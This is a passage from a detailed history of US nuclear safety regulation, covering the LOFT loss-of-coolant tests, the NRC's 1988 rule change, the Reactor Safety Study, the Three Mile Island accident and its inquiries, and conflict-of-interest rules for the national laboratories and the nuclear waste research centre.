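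| Combustion Engineering | Its own codes | Best estimate | 6 |
| Contractor for the utilities' institute | RETRAN | Best estimate | 15.5 |
| NRC licensing staff | WREM, which included RELAP4 | Evaluation model | 36 |
| Exxon Nuclear | WREM-IIA | Evaluation model | 46 |

The two evaluation models were bound to predict late times, because Appendix K did not allow them to include the early cooling. The spread among the best estimates is more worrying, because those teams were aiming for accuracy. Los Alamos got answers 35 seconds apart by changing a single formula.

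RELAP4 got the time nearly right, but in most of the core its highest temperatures were about 100°C above the measured ones, according to Reeder's first report on the test. It had also failed to predict the early cooling in L2-2. The Idaho team had traced that failure mainly to the flow through the break. They reduced the calculated flow to 84.8 per cent of its original value and made the code switch earlier from its formula for liquid water to its formula for a mixture of water and steam. With these changes RELAP4 reproduced the early cooling in L2-2, but when the team used the adjusted code to predict L2-3, it missed the early cooling again.

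An adjusted code may match one experiment only because its errors cancel out. Predictions made before a test are therefore better evidence of a code's accuracy than explanations made afterwards, and the NRC was wise to ask for them. In this case the codes predicted hotter fuel than the thermometers recorded, so a company that relied on them would have overestimated the danger.

### Who paid for LOFT, and who took it over

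EG&G Idaho, which had replaced Aerojet Nuclear as the site's main contractor, ran LOFT for ERDA and then for DOE. The NRC chose the experiments and paid for them, and its spending on them had reached about $50 million a year by 1980. Most of the money went to keeping the reactor and its staff ready, so running fewer tests saved very little. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards described LOFT as the largest single expense in the NRC's safety research.

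In July 1980 the committee recommended that the NRC stop the LOFT tests after fiscal year 1982. It expected the planned tests to answer most of the questions LOFT was suited to, and it suggested offering the reactor to the nuclear industry. A special review group was willing to let the tests continue into 1983, and the NRC accepted its advice. The industry did not take over the reactor, though the utilities' research institute later joined the project as an associate member.

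Other countries were alarmed because they had been using LOFT's results to check their own codes, and no other facility could replace it. Fell and Modro report a further concern that once the people who operated the reactor and analysed its results had dispersed, it would be hard to restart the reactor to investigate an unexpected accident. In spring 1982 DOE approached the Nuclear Energy Agency, a Paris-based body of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), about an international project. By the autumn Germany, Japan and Britain had each offered $5 million, and Austria had offered $300,000. Ten countries eventually joined the project.

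Under an agreement with DOE, the NRC gave up its special claim on LOFT from 1 October 1982, and DOE became responsible for operating and eventually dismantling it (NRC, 1982). The NRC still promised $25 million for the first year and $10 million for each of the next three, if Congress provided the money, which made it the largest contributor to a project that an international board now directed. In return, it kept the right to approve the conditions of one large-break test, which it used to change the test's purpose from damaging the fuel to reproducing the conditions of Appendix K as closely as possible.

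The OECD LOFT Project added eight experiments to the 36 that the NRC had sponsored. In the last experiment, in July 1985, operators deliberately melted a bundle of fuel. Idaho National Laboratory's *Loss of Fluid Test Facility* describes this as partly fulfilling the reactor's original purpose, 22 years after the project began.

### The relaxed rule of 1988

The NRC began to relax its requirements before it changed the rule. In 1983 the NRC staff told the commissioners that they would let companies replace any extra caution in their codes with a statistical estimate of the uncertainty, as long as the codes kept the assumptions required by Appendix K. The rule change, on 16 September 1988, made those assumptions optional too.

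The limit of 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit did not change. A company could keep using Appendix K, or it could make a realistic calculation and add an allowance for uncertainty. For the second option, engineers estimate how much the calculated peak temperature could change if the formulas, measurements and starting conditions were off by plausible amounts, which gives a range of temperatures instead of a single one. The NRC was prepared to accept a plant if the 95th percentile of that range was below the limit, so that the calculated chance of exceeding 2,200 degrees in such an accident was no more than 5 per cent. It conceded that nobody could calculate this probability with full mathematical rigour.

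The new rule also gave companies 30 days to report errors or changes in their codes that altered the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 degrees Fahrenheit in total. Errors in opposite directions did not cancel out, because two large mistakes were a reason to doubt the whole code. If one error raised the temperature by 40 degrees and another lowered it by 40, the total was 80 and the company had to report them.

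Nineteen commenters from the nuclear industry supported the change, which would let some plants produce more power. The objections were few but substantial. Commissioner James Asselstine pointed out that the change would allow plants to hold 5 to 10 per cent more of the radioactive material that a meltdown could release. He asked whether the NRC should forbid power increases until it had resolved the outstanding questions about severe accidents. The NRC replied that the added risk from a 5 per cent increase was negligible compared with the uncertainty about how much material would escape, but it did not address the larger increases in his range.

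Another commenter called the rule change illegal because its only purpose was to save money, and saw nothing wrong with large safety margins. The NRC answered that large margins had made sense in 1974, when little was known, but that money spent on an unnecessary margin could do more for safety elsewhere. It also argued that a large pipe break was so unlikely that the choice of method would hardly affect the risk to the public. If that is right, the research had shown that the cooling systems worked and had made electricity cheaper, but relaxing the rule had little effect on safety.

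The same commenter objected that full-scale data on emergency water bypassing the core were not yet available. The NRC had one full-scale result, from an international programme, which showed a larger margin than the small tests had. In 1988 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained that the NRC's staff confused uncertainty with a probability distribution and misused the term "confidence limits". It thought this would continue "unless some professional statisticians become involved". The criticism was serious because the allowance for uncertainty replaced the old safety margin under the new option.

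The NRC (1999) reported that most emergency cooling calculations still followed Appendix K eleven years after it became optional. A realistic calculation took a lot of work, and a plant that already met the limit had little to gain from one. As of July 2026, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, still required a calculation showing that emergency cooling works.

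### How independent was the answer?

The NRC was in a much stronger position than the licensing staff had been in 1971, because it chose the experiments and its licensing staff could make their own predictions. The results also circulated freely. The laboratory sent the comparison for L2-3 to manufacturers, other laboratories and institutes in Japan and Europe. The internal distribution list includes a J. C. Haire, almost certainly the manager who had testified about censorship in 1972.

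The weak point was that EG&G Idaho ran the reactor, developed RELAP and analysed how well RELAP had performed. Fell and Modro recommend keeping the people who produce data and models independent of those who check them, which the Idaho arrangement fell short of doing. TRAC helped because it came from a different laboratory under a different contractor, but DOE owned that laboratory too. The foreign teams were a better safeguard because they had their own codes, such as Germany's DRUFAN, and sent their own engineers to Idaho, but many of them worked for organisations that also wanted nuclear power to succeed.

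Exxon Nuclear based its evaluation model on WREM, the NRC's code package. NRC staff also used WREM to check Exxon's work, so Exxon and the NRC could both have missed a mistake in the parts the two codes shared.

The findings suited the industry, but this is weak evidence of bias because Appendix K was deliberately pessimistic, and any competent experiment was likely to show that it could be relaxed. The research also revealed an error in the dangerous direction, which a programme that existed to please the industry would have had little reason to publicise. The Dougall-Rohsenow formula, one of those that Appendix K listed as acceptable, overstated how well steam and water cool hot cladding under some conditions.

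The NRC's response to the error is more debatable. It took the formula off the list but let companies keep it in codes it had already approved, unless they made changes that lowered the calculated peak temperature by 50 degrees Fahrenheit or more. It justified this by comparing the companies' codes with its own and finding that the companies' results were still very cautious overall. The decision was reasonable if the NRC's codes were right, and the evidence for that came largely from Idaho and Los Alamos.

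An outside review could have strengthened the case for the new rule. Asselstine asked whether a body such as the American Physical Society should examine its technical basis, but the NRC decided that the Advisory Committee and a second group of experts had done enough. An anonymous commenter from the industry claimed that expert insiders would be afraid to criticise the rule in public. The NRC dismissed this because the commenter gave no specifics, and it is hard to see what else it could have done. However, Kouts had encountered the same fear fifteen years earlier in a room full of safety researchers.

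Kouts had no doubt that the LOFT tests had finally shown that the codes predicted the performance of emergency cooling conservatively, and he believed the country's nuclear plants owe their continued existence to the research. He founded the programme and was speaking to people who had worked on it, so some generosity is to be expected. By his own two conditions, the claim is about half right. The tests gave strong evidence that emergency cooling would work after a large break, but the reliability of the codes is more doubtful. In 1989, a year after the NRC had relaxed the rule, Modro and colleagues found that even the newer versions of RELAP and TRAC calculated the flow of water fairly well but not the temperature of the cladding during the blowdown. The codes erred on the safe side in these tests, which is enough for a licence but does not amount to an understanding of the accident.

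The emergency cooling hearings had been about one kind of accident, a break in one of the largest pipes. On 31 May 1979, two months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Idaho laboratory ran a test in which coolant escaped through a small relief valve. Leach and Linebarger compared the results with the predictions of several codes, including RELAP4 and TRAC. All of the codes correctly predicted the first phase, when only steam was escaping. None accurately predicted the pressure over the following half hour, partly because nobody knew how the valve would behave once water began to flow through it.

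## The Reactor Safety Study and the accident at Three Mile Island

By the time of that test, the NRC had had evidence for more than three years that small leaks deserved more attention. In October 1975 it published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which calculated how likely American reactors were to melt down and how much harm this would do. The study found that small leaks were more dangerous, and breaks in the largest pipes less dangerous, than experts had thought. On 28 March 1979 a small leak led to the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

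### A study that few experts thought possible

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the accident figures that the AEC had withheld since 1965. The AEC refused but promised a new study, according to Bartel (2016) in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history published by the NRC. The old figures described a worst case but not its probability. In the 1960s a contractor had estimated the probability of a catastrophic accident at between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per year. The AEC sensibly did not rely on this estimate.

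Kouts recalls that Harold Price, the Director of Regulation, asked him to lead the new study. Kouts replied that he didn't think anyone could calculate such probabilities, and suggested Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. Stephen Hanauer, who recruited Rasmussen in early 1972, had doubts too, because he thought there was too little data on how often equipment failed. Rasmussen warned him that the results might be inaccurate. Hanauer noted that they might have to learn by trying.

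The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years and cost about $4 million. Of the 60 people involved, about ten were AEC employees, including seven safety specialists on loan from the licensing staff. Most of the others came from companies, universities and the national laboratories, including Sandia, Livermore and Oak Ridge. Many of them worked at AEC headquarters under Rasmussen and Saul Levine, the AEC official who ran the project from day to day.

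Rasmussen reported directly to the commissioners, and the Reactor Safety Study stressed its independence from the AEC's licensing and development staff. It was less independent of the AEC as a whole. Dixy Lee Ray put the project under Kouts's research division, where Levine was deputy head, and Kouts did much of the technical editing himself.

### Adding up the ways to fail

In licensing, by contrast, the AEC's staff listed accidents they considered credible, such as the rupture of a large pipe, and required each plant to have equipment that could cope with them. Engineers call this approach deterministic. The staff judged roughly whether an accident was credible, but did not calculate how often it would happen or how often the safety equipment would also fail.

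Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram to make that calculation. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a leak, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. Each path through the tree is a possible accident. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. If two independent failures must both happen, engineers multiply their probabilities. If either failure alone would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is a good approximation when both are small.

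Suppose that a small leak occurs at a plant once in 1,000 years on average. Two emergency pumps can each replace the lost water, but both draw it through the same valve. With invented numbers, the fault tree might contain three ways to lose the emergency water:

| Cause | Probability when the pumps are needed |
|---|---:|
| Both pumps break down independently (0.01 × 0.01) | 0.0001 |
| Someone has left the shared valve closed | 0.001 |
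| Operators switch the pumps off by mistake | 0.01 |
| **Total** | **0.0111** |

The yearly chance of a leak without emergency water is then 0.001 × 0.0111, or about one in 90,000. Pump breakdowns contribute less than 1 per cent of this, so a third pump would barely reduce the risk, though better training might reduce it substantially. An analyst who left out the operators would get about one in 900,000, which is ten times too optimistic.

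The closed valve is an example of a common-mode failure, in which a single cause disables several pieces of equipment meant to back each other up. Rasmussen's team considered these failures the most uncertain part of the study, because there were too many possible combinations to examine one by one. They were less worried about imprecise failure rates, because they argued that an estimate for a very rare accident could be wrong by a factor of ten or more and still be useful.

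### A useful study with a misleading summary

The team studied two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. They put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year across the 100 reactors they expected by about 1980. According to Bartel, this made core melts more likely than experts had expected, but most would do less harm than many people had feared.

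The results most useful to a regulator showed which accidents mattered. Besides small leaks, the team identified an important risk in station blackouts, in which a plant loses all the electricity it needs to run its pumps. The team also included mistakes by operators and maintenance workers in its fault trees. In 1975, Levine compared the results with the NRC's rules and found some of the rules too strict and others inadequate.

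The public argument was about the executive summary, which compared nuclear power with other dangers. According to the summary, 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was, at one chance in a million per year. When Ray presented the first results to Congress in 1974, she compared the likelihood of a major accident to that of drawing four of a kind twice in poker. But the team had to estimate the odds of a meltdown from limited data, so they weren't known exactly, as poker odds are.

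The graphs in the summary also showed only deaths that would occur soon after an accident. Elsewhere in the summary, the Reactor Safety Study estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would at first cause about 170 cancer deaths a year. Most of the cancer deaths would occur over a few decades, and the total could reach several thousand. A footnote explained the omission, but a reader who looked only at the graphs would have missed the largest part of the death toll.

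In March 1977 Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, told the NRC that many people thought the summary gave a misleading impression of certainty. He asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC instead appointed a group under Hal Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to carry out a technical review of the whole study. Lewis and his six colleagues reported in September 1978.

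The reviewers praised the study's method and recommended that the NRC use it in regulation. But they thought the study greatly understated the uncertainty, made overoptimistic assumptions about evacuations, and dealt inadequately with earthquakes, fires and human error. Fire had already proved a real danger in March 1975, when a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety.

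Six months before the accident at Three Mile Island, Lewis's group also warned that neither regulation nor research reflected the importance of small leaks, human error and transients (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down). This was probably the clearest warning the NRC received from its own reviewers, but the group's report became known mainly for its criticism of the Reactor Safety Study.

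In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. It said that the peer review had been inadequate and that nobody should use the absolute risk figures uncritically, though it still thought the study had important insights. This was easily mistaken for a rejection of the whole study. Ehrlich (1979), in *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, wrote that the NRC had repudiated the study and that the chance of a catastrophic accident was once again "uncertain".

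Ehrlich was right about the absolute figure. Lewis himself told the commissioners that the uncertainties were too large for him to say anything useful about the safety of civilian reactors. But as Kouts points out, many errors cancel out when engineers compare one risk with another. If all the failure rates are too low by the same factor, for instance, the totals are wrong but the ranking of the accidents may still be right. The NRC could therefore have distrusted the figure of one in 20,000 and still paid more attention to small leaks.

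### The valve that stuck open

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps that helped remove heat from Unit 2 at Three Mile Island stopped working. The reactor shut down automatically, but a maintenance error kept the backup pumps from delivering water. Pressure rose and opened a relief valve on the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open. Because of a misleading light in the control room, the operators thought it had closed.

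The emergency cooling system started as designed. Water was escaping through the open valve, but steam forming in the reactor kept the level in the pressuriser high, so the operators concluded that the reactor had too much water. Walker and Wellock report that the operators reduced the emergency flow to a trickle. Researchers later determined that about half of the core had melted by the time experts understood the problem and flooded it. The containment held, and less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor.

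The emergency cooling equipment at the centre of the 1972 and 1973 hearings worked, but the operators reduced its flow. The hearings were about a large break, after which the pressure collapses and automatic pumps flood the core within about a minute, leaving operators little time to interfere. After a small leak, the pressure can stay high for hours, and the outcome depends much more on whether the operators understand their instruments.

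Operators at another plant had already made the same mistake. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The water level in the pressuriser rose, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. After about twenty minutes they discovered the open valve and closed another valve behind it. The reactor had been running at 9 per cent of full power, so it produced little decay heat and the fuel survived.

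Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to warn its customers against turning off the emergency pumps too early, but it had not done so by March 1979. The NRC investigated the event but did not alert other plants either. Walker and Wellock write that the NRC was late to recognise that similar malfunctions had occurred elsewhere, and that nobody had put the information together or passed it on.

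Rasmussen's team had not predicted this exact accident. Surry, the plant they studied of the same general type as Three Mile Island, had a different manufacturer and different steam generators. Bartel notes that their analysis of Surry included no case in which operators misread an instrument and so turned off pumps they needed. The study showed that a small leak could destroy a reactor, but not that a high water level in the pressuriser could be a sign of such a leak. To learn that, the NRC needed reports from working plants such as Davis-Besse.

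Bartel also credits the study with predicting that the containment would hold in the radioactive material from a damaged core. This is generous, because the Reactor Safety Study predicted that the containment would eventually fail if the core melted, and at Three Mile Island the molten fuel never left the reactor vessel. The study was right that most core melts would do little harm to the public.

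The accident is weak evidence that the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of the chance of a core melt, one in 20,000 per reactor-year, was too low. By 1979 American power reactors had run for a total of roughly 400 reactor-years, so the estimate implied a chance of about 2 per cent that at least one core would have melted. The study's summary gives a possible error of a factor of five in its probabilities, which would raise that chance to about 10 per cent, and an event with a 10 per cent chance is not very surprising.

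### What the inquiries found

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The NRC commissioned its own inquiry under Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer. Kemeny's group reported in October 1979 and Rogovin's in January 1980.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island began its findings on the NRC with the breakup of the AEC. Congress had meant to free the regulator from promoting nuclear power, but one serving NRC commissioner still thought the agency was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The President's Commission found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given primary consideration to safety as a whole. It objected in particular to the NRC's use of the word "generic" for a safety problem that affected several plants.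 Once the NRC had called a problem generic, it could license an individual plant without solving it.

Both inquiries criticised the focus on large pipe breaks. Engineers had reasoned that a plant able to survive the largest break could also survive smaller ones. This was sensible for pump capacity, but it assumed that the operators would leave the pumps running. According to Walker and Wellock, the NRC and the industry had also assumed that a large break was the most likely cause of a loss-of-coolant accident, although the Reactor Safety Study had given them good reason to doubt it.

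Rogovin's group blamed management more than equipment, and said that hardly anyone was managing the NRC's separate offices as a whole. In *TMI Lessons*, a critical blog post, Devanney quotes the group's warning that without basic changes in the industry and its regulation, "it could happen again". Devanney notes that Rogovin assumed accidents like this one are intolerable, even though it did the public no detectable radiation harm. Someone who rejects that assumption might judge the NRC less harshly, but the failure to tell other plants about Davis-Besse would still be hard to defend.

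The poor coordination between offices also helps explain why the Reactor Safety Study had so little effect. Levine became the NRC's director of research in 1976 and had considerable freedom to choose projects, but he did not write the licensing rules. According to a guide the NRC funded after the accident, designers and regulators had developed safety requirements for more than twenty years with little use of probabilities. The study's estimates of how likely accidents were did not fit easily into the licensing staff's reviews.

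The research office had not fully acted on the study's findings either. At LOFT, its most expensive project, it tested large breaks first and did not run the relief-valve test until after the accident. The NRC now controlled its own experiments, but it still spent much of its research money on large breaks, the issue that had divided the AEC in 1972.

### Missing, ignored or inherited

The NRC lacked some of the expertise needed to foresee an accident like the one at Three Mile Island. Before the accident, it had paid little attention to how people behave in control rooms, and it had no office dedicated to looking for patterns in reports from working plants. Its computer codes were also less reliable for small leaks than for large breaks.

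But in 1979 the NRC already had the most important information in its own files, unlike in 1971, when the licensing staff had struggled to get information out of Idaho. Its own study had identified the danger of small leaks with the help of seven specialists from the licensing staff, Lewis's group had repeated the warning, and NRC staff had investigated Davis-Besse. The NRC would have learned little more from having its own laboratory.

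The evidence that the NRC ignored what it knew is much stronger. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a 1980 review of eight investigations, lists inadequate training, poor design and inadequate procedures among the causes of the accident. The NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time, but had not considered most of them important "in view of NRC strategy for reactor licensing and design". GAO's finding suggests that the staff judged problems by whether they mattered to the established way of licensing a plant, rather than simply being careless.

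The NRC had inherited that way of licensing from the AEC along with most of its staff, who looked for the same things in an application after the 1974 Act as they had before. The hearings of 1972 and 1973 had probably strengthened the habit, since the industry, the AEC and its critics had spent a year and a half arguing about large pipe breaks. Nobody needed to favour the industry for this to happen, since even a regulator that had never promoted nuclear power could have been slow to give up a method it had spent years defending.

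It is harder to tell whether a promotional attitude also survived. The remark about nurturing an industry was one commissioner's opinion, though that commissioner was well placed to judge. Ehrlich found evidence against it. Resolving the NRC's safety and environmental questions was the second-largest source of delay for new reactors, typically adding about six months, and he described the rules as a strategy of "risk aversion". But an agency can impose long and expensive reviews while assuming that every plant will eventually get its licence, and the "generic" label suggests that the NRC sometimes made that assumption.

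The best explanation is therefore that the NRC ignored expertise it already had, mainly because of licensing habits it inherited from the AEC. Gaps in its knowledge made this worse, and a wish to help the industry may have too.

### Repairs

The NRC stopped issuing operating licences after the accident. It allowed fuel loading and low-power tests again in February 1980 and granted the first new full-power licence that August. Both inquiries had recommended replacing the five-member commission with a single administrator. Carter kept the commission but gave its chairman more power over the staff.

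Several reforms dealt directly with what had gone wrong. The NRC set stricter requirements for training and testing operators, promoted control-room simulators, and stationed at least two inspectors at each site. It also created an office to review data from operating plants, so that someone would be responsible for noticing events like the earlier one at Davis-Besse. New research covered small leaks, damaged fuel and the hydrogen that had collected in the reactor during the accident.

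The research office also started to fill the gaps that Lewis's group had found. It again relied on the national laboratories. Sandia studied fires and human error, and Livermore studied earthquakes. In 1990 the NRC published a new assessment of five plants, based on fifteen more years of research and operating experience. The results were broadly similar to those of the Reactor Safety Study but indicated that the plants were safer than Rasmussen's team had calculated.

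In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using probability calculations in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, alongside its traditional rules. In 1998 Kouts thought regulators were more likely to rely on these calculations too much than too little. He wanted them to use the calculations to find weak points and compare designs, but to distrust the totals.

Some rules took a long time to reflect these changes. The NRC did not issue a rule on station blackout until 1988, thirteen years after the Reactor Safety Study.

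## Conflicts of interest and the separate centre for nuclear waste research

Sandia, Livermore and the other laboratories that helped the NRC after Three Mile Island belonged to DOE, which wanted nuclear power to succeed. A scientist whose laboratory gets most of its income from DOE has a reason to go easy on a reactor that DOE supports. The laboratory may also do paid work for the company the NRC is licensing, or may have helped design the equipment it is reviewing. Even honest scientists can be biased, since people who have spent ten years on a design tend to believe in it.

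In the 1970s the NRC worried more about conflicts of interest at private companies than at DOE. According to GAO's *NRC's Use of Consultants, Contractors, and the National Laboratories* (1979), the NRC spent more than half its budget on outside goods and services, and about 86 per cent of that went to DOE's laboratories. NRC officials said they used the laboratories partly to avoid conflicts of interest. This made some sense, because many of the engineering firms that understood reactors also worked for the utilities. But GAO disagreed that using the laboratories would guarantee impartial advice, and its *Nuclear Regulatory Commission's System for Acquiring and Using Outside Assistance and Expertise* (1979) recommended that the NRC justify each choice.

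In July 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told Congress in a reply that the laboratories' advice was still "free from conflicts of interest". The NRC did agree to record its reasons for using the laboratories, and it drew up a list of acceptable ones. One allowed an office to commission the same work twice so that a second group of experts could check the first, which is an expensive but good safeguard against a biased laboratory.

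### What section 170A requires

Congress had already added a conflict-of-interest rule, section 170A, to the Atomic Energy Act on 6 November 1978. It appears in the U.S. Code as *Conflicts of interest relating to contracts and other arrangements* (2017). Anyone who wants to do research, evaluation or technical support for the NRC must first disclose whatever might keep them from giving "impartial, technically sound, or objective" advice or might give them an unfair advantage over competitors. The NRC's contracting rules mention access to a competitor's secrets and to the NRC's unpublished plans as examples of such an advantage. Contractors must also ensure that their subcontractors comply on subcontracts worth more than $10,000.

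The NRC may sign the contract if it finds that a conflict is unlikely or can be avoided by adding conditions. It could forbid the contractor to work for a particular company until the project ends, for example. If no condition would avoid the conflict, the NRC may sign only if it decides that the contract is in the best interests of the United States, and it must still add conditions that reduce the conflict.

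This last route is called a waiver, and the NRC's most senior manager, the Executive Director for Operations, must approve it. L. Joseph Callan, who held that post in the late 1990s, explained in *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories* (1998) that waivers were for vital work that nobody without a conflict could do satisfactorily.

Section 170A covers DOE's laboratories as well as companies. The NRC never wrote separate rules for the laboratories, so it applied its rules for commercial contracts. Callan reported that these rules had seldom kept the NRC from using a laboratory, because the NRC did not regulate most of what DOE did. He gave research on commercial power reactors as one example of work that generally raised no conflict.

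In practice, the NRC saw a conflict when DOE was applying for a licence or when a laboratory worked for a company the NRC regulated. It did not treat DOE's promotion of nuclear power as a conflict, even though DOE owned the laboratories and concern about promotion was the main reason for breaking up the AEC. Section 170A looks broad enough to cover promotion, since it refers to a contractor's "other activities or relationships". But on that reading, the NRC would have needed a waiver for nearly every reactor experiment it bought from DOE.

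In 2005 Congress relaxed the rule for DOE, the agency that promotes nuclear energy. The NRC may now hire DOE or the operator of a DOE laboratory even if nothing can be done to reduce the conflict, as long as it has "adequate justification". Waivers for private companies and universities must still include conditions to reduce the conflict.

### Conflicts that came to light

In 2010, the NRC Office of the Inspector General audited the laboratory agreements and found potential conflicts of interest in six of the 37 files it sampled. The NRC had granted waivers for three and resolved the other three without one. If the sample was typical, about 30 of the 186 agreements then active involved a potential conflict, and about 15 had a waiver. In two more files, the auditors could not tell whether anyone had considered conflicts of interest. One contained the NRC's request for a disclosure but no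 answer from the laboratory, and the other lacked the laboratory's proposal.

The auditors concluded that the NRC was complying with section 170A, and they made no recommendations about conflicts. However, they worked from the NRC's own files, so they would probably have missed a conflict that a laboratory had failed to disclose.

The NRC's lawyers described the best-documented conflicts of interest at the laboratories. In 1997 DOE was seeking a licence to store debris from Three Mile Island's melted core at its Idaho site, and the NRC's waste office wanted the Pacific Northwest laboratory to help review the store's safety. The laboratory disclosed that its staff were advising DOE on similar storage and belonged to a DOE working group on the subject, though they had not worked on this store. The lawyers were also concerned that DOE, the applicant, would have some control over the review,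 because it had the right to approve the laboratory's work for other customers and would have monitored this job.

The waste office wanted Oak Ridge to help with the environmental review of the same store. But subsidiaries of Lockheed Martin ran both Oak Ridge and the Idaho laboratory, so one subsidiary would have helped the regulator assess a store that the other was going to build and operate. Some Oak Ridge staff had also reviewed an earlier DOE study that they would have had to assess for the NRC. Oak Ridge pointed out that the people on the project had no direct connection with Idaho, but the lawyers advised that Oak Ridge could not do the work without a waiver.

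They also advised against having Pacific Northwest review DOE's design for a shielded cell in which operators would move spent fuel between containers, because the laboratory had been advising DOE on such transfers. The NRC gave all three jobs to the nuclear waste research centre it had set up in Texas. The disclosures had worked as Congress intended, though Callan noted that handling such conflicts individually had delayed the start of work.

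The NRC relies on contractors to disclose conflicts honestly, and its worst known case involved a private company, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC). SAIC advised the NRC between 1992 and 2000, partly on whether to let companies release or recycle slightly radioactive material. It repeatedly certified that it had no conflicts. But according to the Justice Department's *Science Applications International Corporation Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million*, SAIC had business relationships with several organisations that stood to gain or lose from the NRC's decision.

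The NRC ended the contract. DOE then hired SAIC to study the recycling of its own radioactive metal, but cancelled that contract too after complaints from the consumer group Public Citizen and others. In 2005 the NRC gave up the idea of a recycling rule. In 2008 a jury found that SAIC had broken its contract with the NRC and defrauded the government. An appeals court upheld the finding on the contract but ordered a new trial on most of the fraud claims. In 2014, fourteen years after its work for the NRC ended, SAIC settled those claims for $1.5 million without any finding of liability.

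Outside advisers can have conflicts as well. In 2024 the NRC Office of the Inspector General reported on a committee of 13 experts who advise the NRC on medical uses of radioactive material. Two of them had held leading positions in a professional organisation that opposed a petition while the committee was reviewing it.

### When DOE needed a licence for a repository

The repository for the country's spent nuclear fuel and other highly radioactive waste was a much larger project than the Idaho store. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, DOE was to build it deep underground, with a licence from the NRC. In 1987 Congress told DOE to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. DOE's laboratories would do much of the science needed to show that the site was safe. If the NRC had followed its usual practice, it would have asked the same laboratories to check that science.

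In 1985, NRC staff explained the problem to the commissioners in a paper that Callan later summarised. DOE controlled the national laboratories and was paying the best-qualified ones to work on the repository, so the NRC could not use them. Private companies were not much better, because the NRC's contractors were competing for DOE's contracts, which were larger, and winning them. DOE was soon using nearly all the companies with the right expertise.

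The process would also take an estimated 20 to 25 years. A contractor without a conflict of interest at the start might easily acquire one before the end, and the staff thought a licensing board was likely to be strict about this. In the early 1980s, the board for the Shoreham plant on Long Island asked whether Science Applications, as SAIC was then called, had a conflict, and the NRC staff had to prepare an analysis. The company had studied accident risk for both the utilities and the NRC.

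The commissioners decided to create a research centre that would work only for the NRC. *Road to NRC's Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses*, a 1987 conference paper, calls the preparations "long and arduous". In October 1987 the NRC signed a contract with the Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit organisation in San Antonio, to run the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses.

### A laboratory with a single sponsor

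The centre is a federally funded research and development center, a legal form that most of DOE's national laboratories share. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NRC's Oversight of the Agency's Federally Funded Research and Development Center Contract* (2018), such a centre gets at least 70 per cent of its money from the government, which also owns or pays for most of its facilities. It expects to work for its sponsor long-term and has more access to the sponsor's data and staff than an ordinary contractor. The NRC was the San Antonio centre's only sponsor.

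The original charter limited the centre to the NRC's programme on highly radioactive waste, according to *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's federally funded research and development center for the high-level waste disposal program*, a paper from the NRC's waste division. The NRC also controlled any work the centre did for others. An ordinary private contract could last only five years, but the NRC could keep renewing this one. Before each renewal, the NRC had to review whether it still needed the centre, whether anyone else could do the work, and whether the centre was efficient and objective.

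The staff included earth scientists, engineers and specialists in law and information management. They did their own experiments as well as reading DOE's reports. A leaflet from the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses describes how engineers built small models of tunnels and shook them repeatedly to see whether they would survive earthquakes. Geologists put sand on top of a softer layer to study how rock deforms, and visited a uranium mining district in Mexico to learn how radioactive material from a repository might spread.

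The commissioners were pleased enough with the centre in 1991 to extend its contract by five years. Chilk's memo on the decision, *Staff Review of the Use and Need for Continued Sponsorship of the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses* (1991), records that they agreed unanimously and endorsed a plan to widen the centre's work. In 1998, Callan wrote that the centre attracted top graduates and leading experts. This is the NRC's opinion of its own creation, but it does answer the 1950s worry that a separate regulator would struggle to recruit good people.

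The amounts below are the most the NRC could spend under each contract for the centre's main work on waste. They come from the NRC's *Operation of the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses* (2002), the Southwest Research Institute (2007) and the Inspector General's evaluation.

| Contract | Maximum ($ million) | Average per year ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2002–2007 | 86.2 | 17.2 |
| 2007–2012 | 123.0 | 24.6 |
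| 2012–2018 | 75.8 | 13.8 |
| 2018–2023 | 52.0 | 10.4 |

The NRC was prepared to spend nearly $25 million a year, at the peak, on independent advice about one kind of facility. That was probably half to two-thirds of what its research office was spending a year at all of DOE's laboratories in 2009. The NRC could afford the centre because most of the money came from the Nuclear Waste Fund, which utilities had paid into for the disposal of their spent fuel, so the centre did not have to compete with reactor safety for the NRC's ordinary budget.

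### Could the NRC have done this for reactors?

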